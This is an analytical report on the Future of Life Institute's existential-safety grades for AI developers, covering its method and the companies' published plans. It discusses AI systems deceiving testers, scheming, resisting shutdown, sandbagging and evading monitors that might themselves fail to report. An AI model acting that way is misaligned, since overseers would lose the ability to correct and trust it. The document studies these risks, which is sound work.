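# Why every AI developer gets a low grade for existential safety planning

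## Who grades AI developers on existential safety, and the result

For an AI company, existential safety means being prepared to keep AI systems that match or exceed human abilities from causing irreversible catastrophe, including loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, has graded leading AI developers on existential safety since December 2024, and none has scored above a D+. In the fourth edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and covering evidence up to 3 June, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D. The other six companies got an F: Meta, xAI, the European firm Mistral, and the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

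Readers who saw news coverage of the 2026 edition may remember a higher grade. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reported a C+ for Anthropic. That is the company's overall grade, an average across six areas of practice. Existential safety is one of those areas, and the industry's worst.

### What the grade is about

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. They are mostly open about their aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reports that the companies claim they will reach AGI within the decade. Existential safety planning is what a company does now to prepare for the possibility that it will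 succeed in building such systems.

An existential safety plan sets out how a company would handle a system that, for example, does AI research better than its own staff. It covers questions such as who would check the system's work, how they would notice if it were working against them, and what would make the company stop. The company writes and tests the plan before it has such a system, because there may be no second try. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and a court can award damages to the people it harmed. But if a system outthinks its overseers and resists correction, there may be nobody left who can withdraw it.

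The Future of Life Institute grades existential safety on four kinds of evidence: whether a company has published a credible strategy, monitors and restrains its models while its own staff use them, publishes relevant technical research, and supports safety researchers elsewhere. The strategy should cover alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and control (preventing harm from a system that might not). A company can therefore get some credit without having a plan.

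Much of what companies have published takes the form of a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. For instance, a company might test whether a new model can give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, and promise to tighten security or delay the release if it can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have a framework and the other four do not.

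The Future of Life Institute grades a company's framework separately from its existential safety planning. The edition that gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety gave it a B- for its framework. Grading them separately seems right, because a framework commits a company to act when a test comes back positive, but a system more capable than its testers might produce a misleading result. A company that plans to build such a system needs a plan that doesn't rely only on the test.

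The Future of Life Institute has its reviewers grade each company against fixed standards of performance, so a company's grade does not depend on what its competitors scored. Ranks are relative, and some company comes first even when all of them are doing badly. Anthropic, for example, ranks first overall in the 2026 index but has a D+ in existential safety. An engineer choosing between job offers might reasonably care about the rank, but anyone who wants to know whether any of these companies is ready for superintelligence needs the grade.

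### The three raters

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of the three ratings. Its staff collect public material such as research papers, policies, news reports and the technical documents that companies publish alongside their models. They also send each company a survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026. A panel of outside experts then gives letter grades from A+ to F in six domains, which together contain 37 indicators, or items of evidence. The 2026 panel had seven members, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. To average the grades, the institute converts them to points on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. The institute's two-page summary of the 2026 edition lists reputational pressure on companies as one of the index's purposes.

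SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, with a percentage score for each criterion. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who inside the company is responsible for this work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the method to twelve companies, whose median score was 18%. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, so readers can find the exact judgement they dispute. Because SaferAI rates only the frameworks, a company that manages risk carefully will score badly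 if its document is thin, and a company can get credit for a good document before anyone knows whether it will follow it.

On AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman evaluates in technical detail how leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He also runs a companion project, AI Safety Claims. The Future of Life Institute says both projects inspired its own index. It lists AI Lab Watch as last updated on 15 September 2025 and SaferAI's ratings as last updated in July 2026. AI Lab Watch therefore doesn't take into account anything the companies have done in 2026.

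The institute also uses other raters' work. It takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, though its own panel does the scoring. Its evidence for the existential safety grade includes AI Lab Watch's tracking of technical safety research.

### The grades since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies and included a domain called "Existential Safety Strategy". Every later edition uses the name "Existential Safety" instead. The institute added DeepSeek in the summer of 2025, Alibaba Cloud in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and Mistral in the summer of 2026. Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition's release on 2 December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A dash in the table means the edition did not include the company.

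| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (as Zhipu AI until Summer 2025) | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The Future of Life Institute still lists Summer 2026 as the current edition. In it, the institute writes that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety. This is true but imprecise, since the highest grade in the scorecard is a D+ in both the full report and the two-page summary.

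Of the thirty grades in the table, nineteen are F and none is higher than D+. The reviewers' written assessments have been just as consistent. The Future of Life Institute reported that in 2024 the panel judged every company's strategy inadequate for keeping AGI safe and under human control. A reviewer in the summer of 2025 wrote that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan". That winter the institute described all eight companies as racing toward AGI or superintelligence without any explicit plan for controlling it, and in 2026 it wrote that the leading companies lack credible plans to control what they are building.

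No company has ever passed, if passing means that the reviewers think it has an adequate plan. But the Future of Life Institute uses "failing" only for an F, and by that usage three companies avoided failing in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, although according to the institute, the reviewers found that even they had "no explicit safety strategy". They scored above the rest only because they have a longer record of relevant research and have done more to support outside researchers. The D+ is therefore closer to partial credit for useful work that a plan might one day draw on than to a grade for a weak plan.

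An F can mean a score above zero, because the institute averages its reviewers' marks and a low average still comes out as an F. In the overall grades for 2026, for example, xAI got an F with 0.65 points. The scorecard does not give decimals for single domains, so a company can improve a little without any visible change. Meta may be an example, since reviewers noted with approval that it has started to engage with frontier risks, but its grade is still an F. The index also depends mostly on what companies disclose, and the institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from a poor strategy. It is unknown whether any of the six has an excellent plan it has not disclosed, though for xAI the reviewers found no evidence even of a meaningful safety team.

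The three leading companies' grades have risen slightly since the summer of 2025, when they were a D, an F and a D-. On the grade-point scale, where a D+ is worth 1.3, a D 1.0 and a D- 0.7, their average rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 that winter and 1.2 in the summer of 2026. The gain is smaller measured from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same grades they had then, a D+ and a D, while OpenAI has risen from a D- to a D+, after dropping to an F in between. No other company's grade has changed.

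Small changes in a grade may also come from changes in the panel rather than in the company. Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have sat on all four panels, but the other members have changed, and the panel's size has varied between six and eight. If all seven reviewers in 2026 graded existential safety, one reviewer giving a C where a predecessor had given an F would raise a company's average by almost 0.3 points, about the difference between a D and a D+. Anthropic's improvement over the past year is no bigger than that. OpenAI's rise from F to D+ is harder to attribute to a change of reviewers because it is at least 0.6 points, although part of it may only mean that the F was unusually harsh.

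## How the Future of Life Institute's existential safety grade is produced

OpenAI's D+ for existential safety in the Summer 2026 edition is an average of letter grades from outside experts. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public documents and OpenAI's answers to a survey, and summarised them in a few pages that the institute calls a grading sheet. Each expert read the sheet and gave OpenAI a letter grade, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts do all the grading but do not choose the evidence.

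### Collecting the evidence

Sabina Nong, a researcher at the institute, led the evidence gathering, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). The staff emailed the survey to companies on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the day the panel received the sheets. They followed the same search procedure for every company and preferred a company's own documents to reports about it, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. In its introduction, the institute also discusses events that came too late for the sheets, such as a plan that OpenAI published on 8 June.

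The survey lets companies add to what they have made public. Companies can skip any question. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and almost half are about whistleblowing. Only three deal with how a company uses its models internally, which is one of the topics the existential safety grade covers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

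The Future of Life Institute publishes companies' answers in full, so it asks them not to include anything confidential. A company with a secret plan can therefore say that it has one, but can't show it to the reviewers. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one, and it got an F. The reviewers probably had little choice, since any company can claim to have a good secret plan.

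The staff add a summary of Chinese regulation for the Chinese companies, because these companies often respond to government standards instead of publishing voluntary promises as American companies do. The summary is of little help for existential safety because the staff found no binding rules or technical standards that apply, only speeches and policy guidance about keeping AI under human control.

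### What the reviewers read about OpenAI

The sheet for existential safety has a section for each of the domain's four indicators: strategy, internal monitoring and control, technical research, and support for outside research.

The Future of Life Institute's staff began OpenAI's entry on strategy by stating that they had found no explicit strategy for how the company will keep AGI aligned or under control. They then summarised what OpenAI has published on the subject. They also looked for a quantitative safety plan, one that puts numerical bounds on the risk that alignment or control fails, and found none from any of the nine companies.

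OpenAI has disclosed more about its internal monitoring. It has described a system that monitors the coding agents (AI models that write and run code with some independence) used by its staff. A second AI model reads each agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company when the agent seems to act against the user's intentions or break security rules. OpenAI says the system covers all standard internal use of its coding agents. Research on monitoring doesn't count for this indicator unless the company also says whether it uses the method or plans to.

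For technical research, the staff counted publications. They started with Zach Stein-Perlman's list for AI Lab Watch, which runs to July 2025, and extended it to the end of May 2026. The list includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm, such as research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and excludes research on making models more capable. Anthropic has 46 publications on it, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4. The other four companies have none. The count gives minor and major papers equal weight, but the institute links to the full list, so reviewers can judge the papers for themselves.

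The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's support for outside research as mentors for a training programme for safety researchers, credits of up to $1,000 for using its models, and a $7.5 million donation to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. The donation also appears in the entry on strategy, so reviewers read about it under two indicators.

The staff's summaries are not neutral. They wrote on the sheet that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". Before the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at the three leading companies, they had read almost the same words at the top of each company's entry. The reviewers are specialists who know these companies and could follow the links and disagree, so they may have reached the same finding without the staff's influence. But their finding is not fully independent of the staff's.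 A cleaner procedure would give reviewers the documents and summaries without the staff's verdict.

### From the evidence to a letter

The Future of Life Institute chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It assigned them the domains closest to their fields, so not all seven graded every domain. Each reviewer assigned to existential safety gave every company one letter grade for the whole domain and could add comments.

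Each reviewer decides how to weigh the four indicators when choosing a letter grade. Under the instructions, a reviewer who thinks only the strategy matters can give OpenAI an F, while another can give it a C for its monitoring and research. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

The lack of weights also makes it hard to explain a grade afterwards. Google DeepMind got a D and OpenAI a D+, although Google DeepMind has more publications on the list. The Future of Life Institute also credits Google DeepMind with a fund that gives outside researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, which looks at least as generous as OpenAI's $7.5 million. The reviewers may have put more weight on monitoring, where OpenAI describes a working system and Google DeepMind mostly says what it would do if a risk assessment called for it,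 but the published material doesn't show whether that was the reason.

The institute prints a description of each letter grade on the sheet so that reviewers apply the same standards. The table gives the descriptions for existential safety, slightly condensed, beside those for safety frameworks.

| Grade | Existential safety | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive strategy based on evidence, with quantitative safeguards, and research plans for alignment and for preventing loss of control | Comprehensive framework with clear risk identification, modelling, thresholds, mitigations and governance, and strong accountability |
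| B | Strong strategy, with clear alignment objectives and technical pathways that are likely to prevent catastrophic risks | Robust framework that covers the key risks, with defined thresholds and oversight, and minor gaps |
| C | Basic strategy, with general preparedness and a focus on research, but limited technical or measurable safeguards | Basic framework that outlines risks and mitigations, but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance |
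| D | Weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control, and minimal evidence of technical rigour | Weak framework, with vague risks and mitigations, and poorly defined governance |
| F | No credible strategy; the company lacks safeguards or increases exposure to catastrophic risk | No credible framework; mitigations and governance are absent |

A B is harder to get in existential safety than in safety frameworks. A framework gets a B if it covers the main risks and has thresholds and oversight, which a reviewer can check by reading it. To give a B in existential safety, the reviewer has to believe that the company's technical approach will probably prevent a catastrophe. A company can't get that grade just by writing a better document, because the grade depends on whether the research works. This difference may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's B- for its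 framework and its D+ for existential safety.

But the demanding standard for a B can't explain why no company got a C. A C requires only a basic strategy, and its description explicitly allows for limited safeguards. A company doesn't need to have solved alignment or put a number on the risk of failure. Going by the description alone, a leading company could probably get a C with a short official document on how its research and monitoring would work together as its models approach human ability, and what it would do if that research and monitoring fell short. The reviewers may apply a higher standard, since the strategy indicator on the same sheet calls for plans that are highly likely to solve alignment.

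The leading companies would have received less than a D+ if the reviewers had applied the grade descriptions literally. A company with no explicit strategy seems to fit the F better than the D, which is for weak strategies. The F also covers companies that increase the risk of catastrophe, and several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing in a way that risks an irreversible loss of control. Support for outside researchers, which helped the top three score above the rest, does not appear in any of the five descriptions. The reviewers seem to have been similarly generous when grading safety frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, but each got a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams.

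### What the average hides

The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' letters to get a company's score for the domain, then averages the six domain scores to get its overall score. It calls the point value of each letter a grade boundary, and its overall grades are consistent with rounding down. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ (2.3), although it is closer to a B- (2.7). The domain letters are probably rounded down too, since OpenAI's six letters average 2.10 points, below its overall score of 2.28. If so, a D+ in existential safety means an average of at least 1.3 but less than 1.7, and an F means an average below 0.7.

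The institute keeps the individual grades confidential. It does not publish how far apart they were, how many reviewers graded each domain, or the domain averages to a decimal place. It seems to use the decimals to rank companies, though, because it writes that Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and OpenAI in the sixth, risk assessment. That puts Anthropic ahead in existential safety, where both companies have a D+.

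The spread of grades matters because two companies can get the same grade even when reviewers disagree much more about one of them. Suppose four reviewers grade two companies. The first gets two grades of C- and two of D+, and the second gets two Bs and two Fs. Both average 1.5, which is a D+. The reviewers agree that the first company's planning is somewhere between weak and basic. Half of them think the second company's strategy will probably prevent a catastrophe, and the other half think it has no credible strategy. The second company's grade also depends heavily on which reviewers were available. It would rise to a C if one of the reviewers who gave it an F dropped out, and fall to a D if one who gave it a B did. The first company would keep its D+ whichever reviewer dropped out.

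Either pattern could have produced the actual D+ grades. The Fs leave less room for disagreement. If half the reviewers had given a company a C- or better, its average would be at least 0.85, which is too high for an F. So, assuming grades are rounded down, more than half the reviewers must have given each of the six failing companies a D+ or lower. The institute could show which pattern applies to the other three by publishing the highest and lowest grade each company received, without naming the reviewers.

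Readers have to rely on the reviewers' comments to judge how far they agreed, but the Future of Life Institute attributes those comments loosely. In the detailed findings, one reviewer calls Anthropic's plan for reducing risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The key findings present "entirely inadequate" as the judgement of "panelists" on efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Other reviewers may well have agreed, and the low averages suggest that many did, but anyone who reads only the key findings will think that the whole panel agreed about all four companies.

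### Errors in the report and limits of the method

The Future of Life Institute states twice in its full report, and again on its website, that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety. This is imprecise, because the best grade is a D+. Krishan repeated the statement to his readers.

The full report lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in the table but as a C+ in the paragraph above it. The C fits the rule of rounding down, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+ in the winter edition, so a drop of 0.03 points was enough to lower the letter grade.

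There are other, smaller contradictions. The Future of Life Institute gives the number of survey questions as 35 in its account of its method but 34 in its instructions to companies, which matches the total across the survey's four parts. Yet the grading sheet cites OpenAI's answer to question 44. The executive summary introduces nine companies, calls them "the eight companies" in the next sentence, and then names nine. The institute's website describes a scale of whole letters worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, while the full report uses plus and minus grades. None of this changes who passed or failed. But outsiders can't recalculate the grades, so they have to trust the institute's arithmetic and editing, and these inconsistencies make that a little harder.

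The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several larger limits. It cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. OpenAI's credit for monitoring its coding agents, for example, rests on OpenAI's own description of the system. A company that exaggerates its safeguards may therefore get a higher grade than it deserves. The institute also admits that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture. A company that does good work without publishing it may get too low a grade.

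## What a passing plan would contain, and what companies have published

In its grading sheet for existential safety, the Future of Life Institute describes for its reviewers the strategy that a company building AGI should have. This description is far more specific than the one-line definitions of the grades, and covers the technical work, the transition to AGI and who governs such systems afterwards. When summarising companies' documents, the institute's staff noted whether each was a strategy declared by the company's leaders or only a proposal by its safety researchers.

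### What the institute asks for

The technical plan should be "highly likely" to solve the core problems of alignment and control very soon, because many of the companies themselves expect to reach AGI within two to five years. A company should also be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and could reliably keep it from escaping human control. It should also have a written procedure for serious warning signs. If staff discover a month before a launch that their best model has been deceiving its testers, they will be under pressure to find an innocent explanation, and a procedure agreed in advance makes that harder.

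For the period when AI comes to match people in important fields, the institute asks for clear criteria for halting development or release, and a roadmap to cyber-defences that can keep out terrorist groups and states. A thief who copies a model can run it without the owner's monitoring and restrictions, so the rest of the safety plan doesn't protect anyone from a stolen copy. The defences have to be ready before the dangerous system is, because a company can't take a stolen copy back.

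The last group of requirements concerns the world after AGI. A company should explain how it would govern its AGI or let society control it, and how it would stop its own insiders from using the AGI to seize political power. It should also say how it would prevent an extreme concentration of power, and how people would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment. Technical success makes these questions more pressing, because a perfectly controlled system does whatever its controllers want, including things that no army or civil service would have agreed to do.

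The technical requirement depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule, so a company can't truthfully promise to solve alignment within three years. But many of the other requirements mainly depend on decisions. A company could publish next week who can order a halt, what evidence would trigger one, and how many people must agree before anyone uses its most capable model for a sensitive purpose. The immaturity of the science is a poor excuse for omitting these details.

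No company could carry out the whole list, since only governments could redistribute income in an economy with few jobs. The institute is a little inconsistent in how it treats proposals for government action. It excludes documents that mainly advise governments from the strategy indicator, yet it counts OpenAI's call for global governance institutions among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety. A reviewer could reasonably give OpenAI credit for that call or not.

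### Google DeepMind's research agenda

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed answer to the technical part of the list. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains in more than a hundred pages how the company could keep AI from seriously harming humanity. The Future of Life Institute attributes the paper to the company's safety team. But the paper's thirty authors include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and they present it as the company's approach, so it has at least some support from the company's leadership.

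The authors plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks that superintelligence might bring to future work. Four assumptions shape their approach:

- They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level.
- They find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that fit into current training and are quick to put in place, even if slower research might yield stronger guarantees.
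- They think AI could accelerate AI research until there is very little time to react, in which case AI might have to do some of the safety work too.
- They expect no large jumps in capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The paper depends most heavily on the last assumption. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the one before, the company can test its methods on one generation and correct them before the next. It can also put off planning for systems several generations away. Shah and colleagues concede that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to replacing all human labour, they would very likely have missed some major problem. But gradual progress can still be fast. If AI takes over much of the research, a company might go through several generations in the time it now needs to study one, and it would have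 less chance to correct mistakes even though no single step was large.

The paper sorts risks by cause and concentrates on misuse, in which a person tells the AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. The company's safety framework already deals with misuse. Misalignment is harder, and the paper proposes two lines of defence against it.

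The first is to train a model that has the right goals. Someone must judge whether the model's work is good, which becomes difficult once the model knows more than its judges. The paper proposes amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI. In one version, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should point it out and explain it, so the judge can penalise an error they would have missed. Developers then use these judgements in training and search for unusual situations where the model still behaves badly. The approach relies on the hypothesis that hard questions break down into easier ones that people can judge correctly. The paper acknowledges that people may have systematic biases even on fairly simple questions.

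The second line of defence is meant to work even if the first has failed. The company limits what the model can access and monitors what it does, as it would with an employee it doesn't trust.

To decide whether all this is enough, the authors propose safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They describe four types of argument that a model will not do severe harm through misalignment:

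- The model is not capable of it. The authors thought this argument was appropriate for the models of early 2025 but might stop applying soon. By August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet its highest threshold for cyber capabilities.
- The company would notice harmful behaviour and stop it. This has to hold even if the AI systems that do the monitoring are themselves misaligned and choose not to report what they see.
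- The training rewarded the right goals. It is unclear how a company could show that its training covered enough of the situations the model will meet.
- The company understands the model's inner workings well enough to certify that it only produces safe outputs. The authors say they are far from being able to make this argument.

The fourth argument would be the most reassuring, but Google DeepMind has since become less ambitious about the research behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from fully reverse-engineering neural networks and toward more practical work that relies on an incomplete understanding of the model.

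The table compares the paper with the institute's list.

| What the institute asks for | What the Google DeepMind paper offers |
|---|---|
| A plan that is highly likely to solve alignment and control | Two lines of defence, with many open research problems |
| Detection of misaligned systems, and a procedure for warning signs | Monitoring and stress tests, with the response described only as corrective action |
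| Criteria for halting | Thresholds left to the safety framework, which no longer commits the company to pause |
| Protection against theft and attack | Security measures, such as limiting how many people can access a model on their own authority |
| Governance after AGI | Outside the paper's scope |

The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Google DeepMind, which is right only if a research agenda doesn't count as a strategy. Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". They leave out governance, but write that it is at least as important as the technical side.

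There is a good case for giving the paper more credit. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so an honest plan has to include research into how to do it. The paper also proposes methods that the company could put in place at short notice and explains why they were chosen, which is more than listing interesting research questions. It seems to meet the sheet's description of a C, which requires only a basic strategy. Staff at the institute condensed the paper into three short paragraphs, so a reviewer who did not follow the link would have had little idea how much it contains.

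But a plan, unlike a research agenda, also covers what the company will do if the research doesn't succeed in time. Suppose it is 2029, Google DeepMind is about to train a system that outperforms its own researchers, and amplified oversight still works only on easy problems. The approach doesn't specify whether the company would train the system anyway, or who would decide. The reviewers' wording is too harsh for a paper this thorough, but they are right that the company has not made the most important decision.

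*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, uses a broader definition of a plan that includes companies' safety frameworks. The frameworks contain some of what the research papers lack, such as the names of the bodies that review a dangerous result. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for instance, required an affirmative case that the company had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Grading frameworks separately, as the Future of Life Institute does, avoids counting the same document twice, but a company that splits its plan between a research paper and a framework may then look as if it has no plan.

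### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI has written less about methods and more about outlook. *How we think about safety and alignment* is a company statement with no named authors, so it has clearer official backing than a research paper. The Future of Life Institute's staff seem to have been unsure what to call it, since they stated that OpenAI has no explicit strategy and then, a few lines later, referred to this document as its strategy.

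OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks it can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what goes wrong. It calls this iterative deployment, and combines it with layers of safeguards, human control, cooperation with outsiders, and a search for safety methods that improve as models become more capable. As evidence for such methods, OpenAI cites AI-written critiques that helped people notice flaws in a model's work. It believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence too, but admits that this is "not yet proven".

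The document leaves open what happens if that belief turns out to be false. OpenAI expects that it may one day face models whose risks are unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It says it will then work hard to reduce the risks so that people can still have the benefits, for example by limiting access to trusted users or by releasing the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. These options are sensible for a model that people might misuse, but they help less with a model that is dangerous even when only OpenAI has access to it.

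OpenAI's safety framework has a similar gap. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities, but it lists several of the abilities that matter most for loss of control only as "research categories", for which the company is still working out threat models and tests. These abilities include replicating without human help, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests.

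OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed while staff were using it that summer, in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. The company sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, and the method did work as intended. But the tests were not good enough to clear the model for use, and OpenAI found this out from the model's behaviour. It could recover because the failures were small. Iterative deployment is a good way to learn from mistakes that leave the company in charge, but the institute's existential safety domain is about mistakes that end the company's control.

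Some critics think OpenAI's document would be inadequate even if the technical work succeeded. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that competition would push people to remove the restrictions that keep AI a mere tool. A firm that lets its AI make decisions unsupervised will outcompete one that waits for human approval, so people would hand over authority step by step without anyone choosing that outcome. OpenAI's commitment to human control covers only its own designs, so it can't stop customers or rivals from doing this. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its views but objected, in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, to both the strategy and how the company communicates it.

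### Anthropic's scenarios and bumpers

Anthropic has set out its thinking in several documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) describes three possible futures, in which alignment proves easy, moderately hard or very hard. It also names six areas of research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and supervising systems that are hard for people to supervise. Planning for several levels of difficulty is wise when nobody knows how hard the problem is. But for the scenarios to guide decisions, a company needs to know what evidence would show that it is in the worst one, and who has the authority to reach that conclusion.

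"Putting up Bumpers" (2025), by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, is closer to an engineering plan. It proposes surrounding a model with overlapping safety mechanisms and testing it continuously, so that the company catches and corrects misalignment without needing a perfect training method. This would require interpretability, among other tools, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The institute lists Bowman's essay as part of Anthropic's research agenda, but an essay by one researcher doesn't commit the company to anything.

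Anthropic's 2026 safety framework goes further by providing for a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company has promised to show the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors. That lets hundreds of informed people notice if the company falls behind the roadmap, although outsiders may see less of it. The roadmap seems closer to a plan than anything else Anthropic has produced, but the institute's entry on Anthropic's strategy doesn't mention it. The institute may have left it out because it belongs to the framework. If so, Anthropic is another company whose plan the institute divides between two domains.

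In the framework, Anthropic also promises to log and review all critical AI development inside the company, with AI doing much of the reviewing. To its credit, Anthropic is open about the weakness of this, the institute reports. The company expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and a system that is very good at deceiving could undermine those assessments. But Anthropic is still knowingly moving towards making its own safety evidence less trustworthy, and that needs a plan more than almost anything else on the list.

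### Meta, Z.ai and the companies with no strategy

Meta only began to address the subject in April 2026, when it added loss of control to its safety framework as a category of risk, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. The Future of Life Institute's staff note that the framework also lists broader concerns, such as AI acquiring resources or copying itself, and people losing the skills needed to supervise it. Meta made no binding commitment to assess or reduce those broader risks. It did promise to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave, and to test how well the model follows it. The description will cover whether the model accepts being shut down and refrains from seeking power by coercion. The commitment is useful because outsiders can compare the test results with the description, but it doesn't cover what Meta would do with a model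 that resisted shutdown.

Z.ai, which keeps its strategy internal, also told the institute that the field is developing rapidly and the solutions are still uncertain. Anthropic and Google DeepMind face the same uncertainty, but they published their thinking and described it as provisional. Z.ai said in the survey that it has formal risk management for internal use of its models, covering scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) and AI research, among other risks. It also supports keeping a model's reasoning understandable to people. Z.ai got an F, but these answers show that someone at the company has thought about the problem.

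The staff found no existential safety strategy at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, though xAI had made some early efforts to engage with the subject. One criticism in the 2026 edition is that the Chinese companies show "complete passivity" by leaving the matter to their government. That seems fair, since the staff found no binding Chinese rules on existential safety for them to follow.

### Whether detection counts as prevention

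Some reviewers objected to the companies' safety methods as well as to the missing plans. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". The reviewer also complained that interpretability deals with most problems when it should deal with all of them, and that it focuses attention on the model's internals rather than on the circumstances in which people use the model.

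Detection can prevent harm if a company discovers before release that a model has a hidden goal and therefore doesn't release it, so "detection is not prevention" is too strong as a general claim. But the company has to make the discovery in time and act on it. Acting on it would mean giving up a valuable product while competitors kept selling theirs, and the reviewers have reason to doubt that companies would do this, because the leading ones have weakened their promises to pause. A company that detects the problem may also not know how to build a model without it. If it can only detect misalignment, it may end up with a series of models it can't safely use and strong commercial reasons to use one of them.

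The complaint about "most" problems matters more for existential safety than elsewhere. A spam filter that catches most spam is useful because the spam it misses is only a nuisance. If the problems that escape detection in an AI system include one that leads to an irreversible loss of control, catching most of the others offers little reassurance. The complaint about circumstances is less convincing as a criticism of the leading companies, since none of them relies on interpretability alone. Google DeepMind's second line of defence, for example, consists almost entirely of restricting what a model can access and monitoring it.

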